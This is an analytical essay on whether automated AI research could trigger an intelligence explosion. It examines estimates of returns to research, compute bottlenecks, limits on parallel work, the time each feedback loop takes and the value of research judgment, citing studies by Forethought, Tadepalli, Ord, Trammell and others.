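Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, they divide that rate by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency and research effort both double every year, r is 1.

### Ten years of doublings

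The timing of an explosion depends on more than whether r is above 1. Suppose AI does all the research, β and λ are both 1, and A takes 12 months to double for the first time. Each later doubling needs twice as much research as the one before, but research capacity grows by a factor of 2^r, so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings in ten years | Growth of A in ten years | Blow-up |
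|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 2 times | 3.5 | 11-fold | Never |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 5.8 | 54-fold | Never |
| 1 | The same | 10 | 1,000-fold | Never |
| 1.07 | 0.95 times | 13 | 9,600-fold | After 21 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | No limit | No limit | After 7.7 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | No limit | No limit | After 3.4 years |

At r = 1.5, the doublings take 12 months, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and so on. Their total never exceeds 41 months, so in the equation A reaches infinity at that point. No real technology would reach infinity, and Ord shows that even in theory this would require the time for one turn of the loop to shrink rapidly toward zero. The 41-month point is best read as the latest time by which something outside the equation has to slow A's growth.

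The row for 1.07 is particularly relevant because that is Tadepalli's central estimate for one of the two returns in his model. Progress accelerates by itself from the start, but after ten years A still takes about six months to double. One year would then bring slightly less than two years' worth of progress at the original pace. A year with five doublings would begin only after about 16 years. For such a year to end within the decade, r would have to be at least 1.13.

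The starting pace matters just as much. If the first doubling took six months instead of twelve, r = 1.07 would be enough to fit five years of progress into one year before the decade was over. Forethought estimated in 2025 that efficiency was already doubling about every six months. It guessed that once AI could do all the research, millions of AI researchers might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, r = 1.07 would produce a blow-up in 21 months.

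From such a start, the first year could be very fast even with r below 1. Forethought calculates that at r = 0.7, with a first doubling of one month, AI's research capacity would grow about 30-fold in just under a year before slowing down. The dividing line is r = 1 whether we count doublings of research capacity, as Forethought does, or doublings of A, as in the table. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last by Forethought's measure and 1.23 times as long by the table's.

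The calculation also treats r as constant. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a field with a limited supply of discoveries and finds that acceleration can start and then stop as that supply runs low. A major new idea might open up more discoveries and restart it. Burtsev also finds that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. A lab can move fast because it has many chips and people, while a self-improvement loop that has just passed the threshold may at first look like ordinary progress.

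### Estimates from past research

Eth and Davidson used estimates by Epoch AI to infer r from the history of several kinds of software. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition (with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Preliminary work suggested that r was at least as high for language models as for image recognition. Tadepalli cites a later estimate for language models of 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

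Most of these estimates are above 1, and Forethought concluded that the feedback would probably be strong enough for progress to accelerate once AI could do all the research. But the estimates come from periods when people did the research, and the one for image recognition counts researchers but not their computers. Researchers also got more computing power almost every year. If some of the progress came from that, r for research effort alone is lower than estimated.

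The estimates also do not measure how close AI is to doing all the research. A value of r = 1.4 describes what would happen after full automation, so it does not show that the loop is strong enough for runaway progress today, when people still make many of the decisions.

### The loop with today's AI

To measure the present loop, Cunningham and colleagues work out how much more research a lab gets done when its models score one point higher on the ECI. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three numbers:

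returns to research × research gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1.

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had each been growing about threefold a year. For the last number, they used the historical relationship between training compute and ECI scores. Each doubling of compute went with a gain of about 4.5 points, and they assumed that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency does the same. (The paper uses natural logarithms, in which the value is 6.5.)

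Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, but with returns of 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research. To meet the condition for runaway progress, those 4.5 points therefore have to double the amount of research a lab does, or increase it by roughly 15% per point. Anthropic would have met the condition if the one-point step from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

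The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave no clear benefit at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for Opus 4.8, 16 points higher, they use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. That comes to 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have multiplied research productivity roughly tenfold. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the return per point to be rising. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

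This average could hide a recent change. The loop had not passed the threshold if the gain was spread evenly over the 16 points, but if the entire fourfold gain came with the last nine, the return on those points was above 15% and the loop had already passed it.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues took threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 estimate, but also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth that covers the whole process of building a model. If the tenfold figure were used and their other inputs stayed the same, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% per point. The loop would then be strong enough for runaway progress even at their original estimate of 9%. A third estimate, of 2.5-fold growth in efficiency for the initial training of large models, would raise the threshold to 18%.

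*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) links to the same model but is more skeptical. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas going from 9% to 15% would make it only about 1.7 times stronger. If the other inputs stayed the same, Naam's range would mean that each ECI point adds just 1.5% to 3% to research productivity. Productivity would then grow by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 over 16 points, compared with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

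That is lower than the staff survey suggests but not absurd, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps and labor is only one input to research. Naam also thinks labs may need better AI just to maintain their current pace. If so, AI could contribute a lot without accelerating progress.

### More skills and more workers

Tadepalli objects to treating research capacity as a single quantity. The standard equation implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

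Self-sustaining acceleration requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only humans can do limit the lab's progress, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks without getting more chips, so a fixed supply of AI labor is spread across more kinds of work and cannot keep up as ideas get harder to find.

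Each kind of progress therefore has its own returns, and the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates. Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07. The compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the number of researchers has grown by a factor of about 2.4. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 needed for the next doubling to happen as quickly as the last. If the returns were 7% lower, they would fall below 1.

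The estimate for capability returns is much higher, at 3.45, which means each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling set by human-only tasks about 11-fold. It is based on METR's time horizons, which had been doubling every 131 days since 2023, with 46% of that growth attributed to better software.

Time horizons may be a poor guide to work inside a lab. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's results and ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Tadepalli's estimate depends on how fast horizons grow, not their length, so it could still be right even if the horizons are 41 times too long. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and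 October than the extrapolations predicted.

With Tadepalli's other central inputs unchanged, growth in horizons could slow to one doubling about every 15 months before capability returns fell to 1, but efficiency returns leave almost no room for slower growth.

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that span the published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, only the capability return was in 37%, only the efficiency return was in 7%, and neither was in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support such an estimate.

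The figure also covers any self-sustaining acceleration, however slow. The lower of the two returns had a median of 0.99 and a 95% interval of 0.44 to 2.21. In the worked example, a return of 1.13 produced a year with five doublings within the decade. If the values follow a log-normal distribution, a little over a third of the simulations would reach that level. The share would be higher with a faster start.

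### Why the estimates differ

The results are easier to compare if the strength of the loop is measured on a scale where 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. For Cunningham and colleagues, that strength is their estimated gain per ECI point divided by the gain they say is needed to reach the threshold.

| Source | Published | Situation | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | March 2025 | AI does all the research | 0.8 to 3.5, depending on the field |
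| Cunningham and colleagues | September 15, 2026 | AI helps researchers as it did from early 2025 to mid-2026 | About 0.6 and rising |
| Naam | September 27, 2026 | Current AI | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Tadepalli | October 27, 2026 | AI takes over tasks at the recent pace | 1.07, with wide uncertainty |

Much of the disagreement is about which situation to measure. Forethought's numbers and those of Cunningham and colleagues can both be right, because the feedback loop may be too weak for runaway progress while people do much of the work but strong enough once AI does all of it. Tadepalli's figure for the returns to research (1.07) is also close to that of Cunningham and colleagues (1). Their analyses differ on how much of the gain from better AI feeds back into research, and over what period.

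A more serious problem is that nobody knows how fast algorithms are improving. Tadepalli combined four estimates, which range from 9% growth in efficiency a year to more than a tripling. The lowest comes from researchers who retrained older kinds of models and found that most past gains appeared only when training compute was large. If this is right, a lab that stopped adding chips would make much less progress than the other estimates predict. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, while learning all the other inputs would remove 24%.

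All four calibrations also predate METR's November 5 estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) added more data on November 18, including OpenAI's own version of the ECI. At least for Anthropic, the new measurements undermine Naam's September claim that there were no signs of acceleration.

These figures do not clearly show that AI improving AI has passed the threshold for runaway progress. If the faster pace means that AI has roughly tripled Anthropic's effective research effort since October 2025, and its models gained at least ten ECI points in that time, then each point increased research effort by at most about 12%. This is higher than the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimated but below the 15% they say is needed. If algorithms were already improving tenfold a year, though, the threshold would be 7%, and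 the loop would have passed it.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that diminishing returns put the burden of proof on those who claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Because ideas usually get harder to find, Thorstad thinks we should expect such growth to slow down unless there is strong evidence that it won't. Thorstad thinks much of the supposed evidence merely describes AI improving rapidly or restates the claim.

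Bloom and colleagues showed that the design effort behind Moore's law had grown enormously, which makes it an example of diminishing returns. In one of the arguments Thorstad examines, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that roughly constant design effort had historically doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months. If the effort had been constant, a more intelligent designer could make each doubling come sooner than the last. Because the effort grew, Bostrom's argument needs to overcome diminishing returns.

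Diminishing returns can coexist with a high r. Transistor counts doubled about twenty times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. That gives an r, the number of transistor doublings per doubling of researchers, of about 5. If a chip with twice as many transistors had also done twice as much research on chips, progress would have accelerated dramatically. Progress didn't accelerate that way because people still did most of that research. For the US economy as a whole, the same calculation gives a value below 1, since research effort has grown faster than productivity.

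Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance. The ECI follows this pattern, rising by about the same number of points with each doubling of compute. But linear growth in a score can still produce exponential growth in research productivity if each additional point makes researchers 9% more productive.

These replies show that an explosion is compatible with diminishing returns, not that it will happen. Thorstad is right that concluding that one will happen requires positive evidence. The calibrations now provide some, but their central values lie on both sides of the threshold for runaway progress.

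The objection is strongest against the claim that AI will go orders of magnitude beyond people, because r would have to stay above 1 for a very long time. An explosion by 2036 under a looser definition would require much less. At r = 1.5 in the worked example, the year with five doublings comes after three earlier doublings, so A has to double eight times, or grow 256-fold. The 700-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency since GPT-2 exceeded that, though it took seven years and labs were adding people and chips throughout.

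## Experiments need compute and time

In the growth equation, a lab gets more research done whenever its AI becomes more efficient, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI does research as well as experts at today's running costs, one leading company's compute could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. But the company would not have a thousand times as many chips for experiments, and its AI researchers would still have to wait for the results.

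### Why researchers test ideas on chips

No theory reliably predicts whether a change to the training process will improve a large model, so researchers have to train models with and without the change and compare them. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments, partly because labs need to know whether a method still works at larger scales.

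A lab doesn't have enough compute to test every idea at full size. It could instead use the compute for one full training run to run a thousand tests on smaller models, but the results may not hold for the large model.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) discusses two rules for dividing a growing compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. A team led by Jared Kaplan published the first in 2020, and it added relatively little text. In 2022, another team found that the model and the text should grow in equal proportion, which became known as "Chinchilla" scaling. The two rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan's team tested but diverge at larger ones. Later researchers traced the first rule's error partly to the small size of the test models.

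A change that helps at small scale can even hurt at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in 2026, cites research on removing low-quality text from training data. This helps when compute is scarce, but with enough compute it is apparently best to remove nothing.

Improvements can also overlap. Gundlach's team tested several changes separately and multiplied the gains, which predicted a 21.7-fold saving in compute. When the team combined the changes in one model, the saving was 7.9-fold. A lab with a thousand promising small results therefore still has to find out which ones work together.

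### Ten times the labor on the same chips

Economists often use a formula called the CES production function for two inputs that can partly replace each other. With equal weights on labor and compute, it is

F = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

F is effective research effort, L is research labor, and K is compute for experiments. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, whereas in Tadepalli's model it was between the tasks that people and AI do.

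Suppose labor and compute both start at 1, and labor rises to 10 while compute stays the same. At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(L × K), the "Cobb-Douglas" form that Cotra used, and research effort rises 3.2 times. At σ = 0.5, where labor and compute are strong complements, it rises only 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8 times. Amdahl's law gives the same result for a job in which half the time is spent waiting for chips. Even unlimited labor would eliminate only the other half, so research effort could at most double.

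| σ between labor and compute | Labor up 10 times | Labor up 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | None |

For a tenfold increase in labor, values of σ from 0.5 to 1 give fairly similar results. The results differ much more for a thousandfold increase, which is roughly what full automation might bring. We therefore can't learn much about what would happen later from measurements of today's modest gains.

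The value of 0.71 is close to an estimate for labor and capital in US manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy imply ceilings of about 2 to 100 times the present pace.

Anthropic's recent acceleration is some evidence against the lowest values of σ. If AI doubled the pace of progress, which is METR's higher estimate, algorithms had to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, more than σ = 0.5 allows. But if AI sped up progress only 1.4 times, the figure for all developers, algorithms improved 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which is possible at σ = 0.5. The acceleration doesn't test the milder view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace.

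### What four companies' spending shows

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ directly. They collected data on staff numbers, wages, compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

They estimate σ from how companies respond to changes in the price of compute relative to wages. The more easily a company can replace staff with compute, the more compute per employee it should buy when compute becomes relatively cheaper.

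Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily labor can substitute for compute, in two ways. The first treats compute as the input to research and gives σ = 2.58, so labor could easily make up for a shortage of chips. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, counts how many of those a company has the compute to run, and gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

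The same spending can support both answers. Suppose wages stay constant, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and companies use 100 times as much of it both for research and for their largest training runs. They also triple their research staff. Their spending on research compute then rises tenfold, and their spending on staff rises threefold.

- If the input is compute, it became cheaper and companies shifted their spending toward it. They were substituting compute for labor, and σ comes out at 1.5.
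- If the input is near-frontier experiments, each one now needs 100 times as much compute and costs ten times as much. Companies spent a larger share of their money on experiments even though the price had gone up, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. σ comes out at 0.5.

If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, Whitfill and Wu find that runaway growth requires ideas to become easier to find so quickly that even a constant human staff would make ever faster progress. They consider this fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, fixed compute does not prevent runaway growth, although diminishing returns still might.

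The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fits badly with Epoch AI's finding that experiments take most of the compute budget. It also pushes the second estimate toward zero, because it makes research compute rise in step with the size of training runs, whatever happens to wages and chip prices.

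Critics also point out that the training figures come from a public list of notable models and leave out much of the compute companies use. One critic calculated that the figures imply about $30 million of research compute for OpenAI, which spent at least $1 billion in 2024. The undercount could bias σ, but only if the proportion left out varies from year to year. The method also assumes that companies can choose the cheapest mix of staff and chips. Critics object that they may not be able to, because hiring quickly is difficult and large buyers of chips may get discounts.

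The first estimate is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. In one of the paper's own checks, a different method reduced it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the dividing line. Whitfill and Wu also point out that if compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. This makes the second version somewhat more believable, but Chan and colleagues are right to call the evidence mixed. We still need to know whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

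### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues provide the best evidence that many do. They compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that even an early Transformer would have about a 350-fold advantage.

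An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team could account for a 3,360-fold gain at the largest budgets. Measured in doublings, 88% of that gain came from two changes, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, which both improve efficiency more as training runs grow. At small scale, all the changes the team tested or found in the literature produced a combined gain of less than 100-fold.

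Algorithmic efficiency can therefore appear to improve year after year without any new discoveries. Suppose a company trains a larger model every year with the same modern design. Its efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. The apparent progress comes from using an existing discovery at larger scales, so it would stop if the company stopped increasing its training compute.

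Using an earlier version of the paper, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months at a fixed, fairly small scale. Almost all of the gains at that fixed scale came from the invention of the Transformer. If the returns to research fell in the same proportion, an *r* of 1.5 would drop to about 0.8, and progress with fixed compute would slow down instead of accelerating.

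A University of Chicago team's review, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach's team counted "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text, as a constant twofold gain. But Forethought cites two later studies that put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold and found that it increases with compute.

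However, Gundlach's team extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so small errors in the measured trend could greatly change the result for large training runs. The team also ran no experiments on training data, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data might account for most software progress.

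The study also leaves out reinforcement learning, which has driven many recent gains. Forethought suspects, without conclusive evidence, that reinforcement learning depends on scale too, because a model must already succeed at some tasks before training can reinforce those successes.

METR found that progress has doubled at Anthropic, but the company's training compute kept growing throughout, so the finding doesn't establish that progress can double without more compute. Davidson notes that algorithmic progress might be much slower if researchers couldn't keep moving to larger scales.

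Scale-dependent algorithms do not always count against an explosion. Larger training runs might make new kinds of improvement possible, so we can infer little from past progress at small scale about how much remains to be found. An explosion that began in the 2030s, with much larger training runs, might draw on discoveries that today's labs could not use. Scale also makes good ideas easier to recognize. Forethought gives the example of a world that never discovered the Transformer. With today's compute, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it.

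### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought's 2025 analysis offers several reasons to expect compute to be less of a constraint than economic estimates suggest.

The most important way around a limited supply of chips is that experiments can come to use less compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability. The number of experiments then grows along with the AI workforce, even though the number of chips does not. This works well if experiments can keep using models of a fixed capability. If they have to keep up with the largest models, the benefit disappears, because the lab uses the same efficiency gains to make those models more capable. A lab could stop enlarging its largest models for a while, but it would then miss discoveries that appear only at greater scale.

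Forethought replies that near-frontier experiments cannot be essential. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size. Yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is a good argument that such experiments are not strictly required, but leading companies may have avoided the shortage by increasing their own spending. A company that spends 100 times as much on its largest model can still run as many tests at a thousandth of that model's size if its research budget has also grown 100-fold.

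Researchers can also get better at extrapolating from small models to large ones. Chan and colleagues note that some predictions from very small models already work. For example, Gundlach's team detected the growing advantage of the Transformer in models that are tiny by today's standards, by comparing the designs at several sizes and measuring how the gap changed. Researchers could do the same for many more ideas. But some ideas may make small models worse and large ones better, and a lab that tests only at small scale would probably reject them.

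Choosing better experiments would help too. *TasteVal* (2026) expresses this skill as a compute multiplier and finds that, for recent models, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points. Researchers can also stop unpromising runs early. Economists' estimates of σ mostly describe what happens when a company hires more workers, and do not cover workers who become smarter or think faster.

Those estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two. Nobody has tested the formula for a thousandfold change. Forethought also argues that fast AI researchers might reorganize a lab's work around plentiful labor in days or weeks, not years.

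Forethought judged that σ was most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would let an acceleration get well under way before a shortage of compute stopped it. In 2025 it put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. It defined an explosion as "effective" training compute, which combines compute and efficiency, growing 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. That much growth would normally take four to five years at the rates Cunningham and colleagues use.

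The low end of this range for σ seems more plausible than the high end. At σ = 1, enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments, but capable researchers have drawn the wrong conclusion about scaling rules from small tests. A ceiling of 32 would still easily allow an explosion in the looser sense.

### Limits on working in parallel

A lab with unlimited chips could still run short of time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that researchers can divide their work only so far. Unlike a second factory with the same equipment, which doubles the output of goods, a second team that makes the same discovery as the first adds no new discovery.

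The standard growth equation includes a penalty for duplicated work, λ, but no limit on the speed of progress. At λ = 0.7, it implies that a lab with 370 million times as many researchers could progress a million times as fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No matter how many engineers join a robot factory, they cannot double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they need to find possible improvements, build them, test them and usually repeat the process several times.

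Two things limit how much extra chips and AI researchers can speed up AI research. Experiments have "serial depth", meaning that each step of a training run starts from the result of the step before. More chips can run more experiments in parallel, but they can't run all the steps of a single training run at once. A million AI researchers are also useful only if they can coordinate by dividing up the promising ideas, avoiding repeated work and combining what they learn.

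Trammell calls the tools for doing this "parallelization technology", with Anthropic's teams of cooperating AI agents as an example. What happens after full automation depends on how fast these tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual calculations hold.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
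- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

AI systems that do research can share code, notes and results immediately and don't need years of training, so replacing human researchers with them might bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But Trammell shares Salvaggio's worry about copies of one model, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Future training might make AI teams more varied than human ones.

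Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and mainly objects to confident forecasts of when it will happen. Hardly anyone has measured how far AI research can be split up. Researchers could test this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, with a fixed deadline. They could then see when extra agents stop helping and whether better coordination tools move that point.

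### The time for one turn of the loop

The growth equation treats feedback as continuous, with every small improvement immediately speeding up the next. In practice, a lab benefits from a better model only after building it and putting it to work. Ord calls the time for one round of this feedback the "generation time".

If each generation takes a fixed time, capability can't reach infinity by any date, because only a finite number of generations fit into the time available and each adds a finite amount, however large. "Singular" growth, which does reach infinity by a particular date, would require a lab to complete infinitely many generations in a finite time.

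Suppose the first turn takes 12 months and each later turn takes half as long as the one before it (6 months, 3 months and so on). All the turns together take 24 months. If capability rises without limit over those turns, it reaches infinity within two years. Even a constant gain per turn would be enough.

Now suppose the second turn takes six months, the third four, the fourth three and so on, with the nth turn taking 12/n months. The turns still shrink toward zero, but their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity. The lab would still complete about 12,000 turns in ten years, and the last would take about 43 minutes. Growth can therefore be extremely fast without being singular.

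Ord thinks it very unlikely that any generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. The table shows how long several steps take now, using figures from Ord, Chan and colleagues, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The last column shows how many times in a row a lab could complete each step in a decade at its current speed.

| Step | Time | Times in ten years |
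|---|---|---|
| Redesigning the software around a model | As little as seconds | Millions or more |
| Large training run | 3 months or more | Up to 40 |
| Buying a large number of chips | About 6 months | 20 |
| Building a data center | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years | 3 to 5 |
| Significantly upgrading a chip factory | 2 years | 5 |
| Building an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years | 2 |

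**Training.** If algorithms become ten times more efficient, a lab must choose between training an equally capable model in 9 days instead of 90 and spending the full 90 days on a much stronger one. Chan and colleagues suggest that labs could avoid long runs by repeatedly training an existing model further, but they do not know how much this can improve the model. The fastest self-improvement loops change only a small part of the system. For example, an agent might improve for a while by rewriting the software around its model, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

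**Evaluation.** Checking a model's answers to ordinary questions can be quick, because a lab can run thousands of short tests at once. But testing whether the model can manage a long research project takes at least as long as the model's attempt. Faster chips would shorten the attempt, but more chips would mostly allow more attempts at once. As models take on longer tasks, evaluation could take longer even as other steps in improving AI get faster.

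Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. Models can produce their own training data in mathematics and coding, where a program can quickly check the result, and AI research has some of the same advantages. In biology and other fields that depend on the physical world, feedback may be slower and more expensive. A loop that improves AI at AI research could therefore be much faster than one that improves it at everything.

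**Chips.** An explosion driven by software alone would not need new factories. But if experiments run short of compute, the hardware loop matters, and only about two generations of new factories can be built one after the other in a decade. AI could shorten the design work and find better chips for existing factories to make. Construction and new manufacturing methods are harder to speed up, and Ord expects a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing method to take decades.

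These delays could matter at the speeds Chan and colleagues calculate. Based on past returns to research, and assuming no other bottlenecks, they find that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks, less than half the length of a large training run. To keep up that pace, a lab that still needed three months for each run would have to gain two and a half years' worth of today's progress from each one, or make most of that progress between runs.

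### Faster than exponential, but never singular

Ord's main example of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity is

Ȧ = A log(A).

Here the growth rate rises only in proportion to the logarithm of A, which makes growth "doubly exponential". If A starts at 2 and squares itself every year, it goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and passes four billion in the fifth year. After ten years A has more than 300 digits, but it is still finite.

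In the standard growth equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time, which is why an *r* above 1 always produced a blow-up date. Other models with continuous feedback allow growth that is faster than exponential without a blow-up, but only in a narrow range of cases. Once Ord gives each turn of the loop a minimum length, this kind of growth becomes the normal result whenever progress keeps accelerating.

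An observed acceleration is therefore not enough to identify the kind of growth under way. If some measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the pattern could continue forever without a singularity. Shorter doubling times also don't show that each turn of the loop is taking less time. A lab could take a year for every turn and still double its capability more and more quickly if each turn brought a larger gain. Ord suggests requiring leading labs to report their generation times.

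In the path Ord finds most plausible, growth starts at the pace that human researchers can sustain, then accelerates as AI shortens the loop. When the loop can't get any shorter, growth settles at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and later levels off as improvements run out. This path could easily include an explosion in the looser sense. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

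An explosion by 2036 therefore depends mainly on how much a lab gains from each turn and how long the turn takes. Five years of progress in one year would mean a gain of at least 50 ECI points. If a turn takes three months, each one has to add 12 or 13 points, which is most of the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. If a turn takes one month, about four points would be enough.

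## Research judgment: choosing what to try and reading the results

When chips limit how many experiments a lab can run, the gain from each round of AI improving AI depends on which experiments the lab runs and what it learns from them. Companies have handed less of this work to AI than of coding. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR review of four leading AI companies that found no evidence that any of them relied on AI agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

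### What poor judgment costs

Research judgment covers several skills, and a researcher can have some of them without the others. When compute for experiments is scarce, each weakness wastes it in a different way:

- A lab that chooses the wrong problem gets little from its experiments, even if they all succeed.
- A lab that can't predict which experiments will pay fills its chips with failures while better ideas wait.
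- A researcher who doesn't notice that a result is odd may mistake a bug for a discovery, and the lab then spends more compute following it up.
- A researcher who misses the main finding has paid for an answer without getting it, so the lab may have to pay again.
- A researcher who can't drop a dead end keeps using chips long after the results have stopped being useful.

Suppose a lab has enough chips for 100 experiments. If 2% of its ideas succeed, it can expect two successes, and it would need to run 500 experiments to expect ten. If better judgment raised the success rate to 10%, the lab could expect ten successes from the original 100 experiments, so the improvement in judgment would be worth as much here as five times as many chips.

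| | 2% chooser | 10% chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes from 100 slots | 2 | 10 |
| Slots needed for ten successes | 500 | 100 |
| Chance that 100 slots bring no success | 13% | 1 in 38,000 |
| False gains for every ten real ones | 24 or 25 | 4 or 5 |
| Successes from 100 slots if failures stop early | 7 or 8 | 31 |

The row on false gains assumes that luck makes 5% of useless ideas look like improvements. With 500 slots, the 2% chooser would see about 35 apparent gains, but only ten would be real. The lab would have to retest them all or risk building many useless changes into its next model.

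The last row assumes that the lab can recognize and stop each failure a quarter of the way through. This would almost quadruple the 2% chooser's successes, even if its ideas were no better.

Forecasting can also make up for weak ideas, because AI can generate many ideas with little compute. Of 1,000 ideas with a 2% success rate, 20 would work. A forecaster who kept half of those 20 and rejected about nine in ten of the others would leave 100 ideas, ten of which would work. The lab would then get as many successes from the same number of experiments as someone who chose ideas with a 10% success rate.

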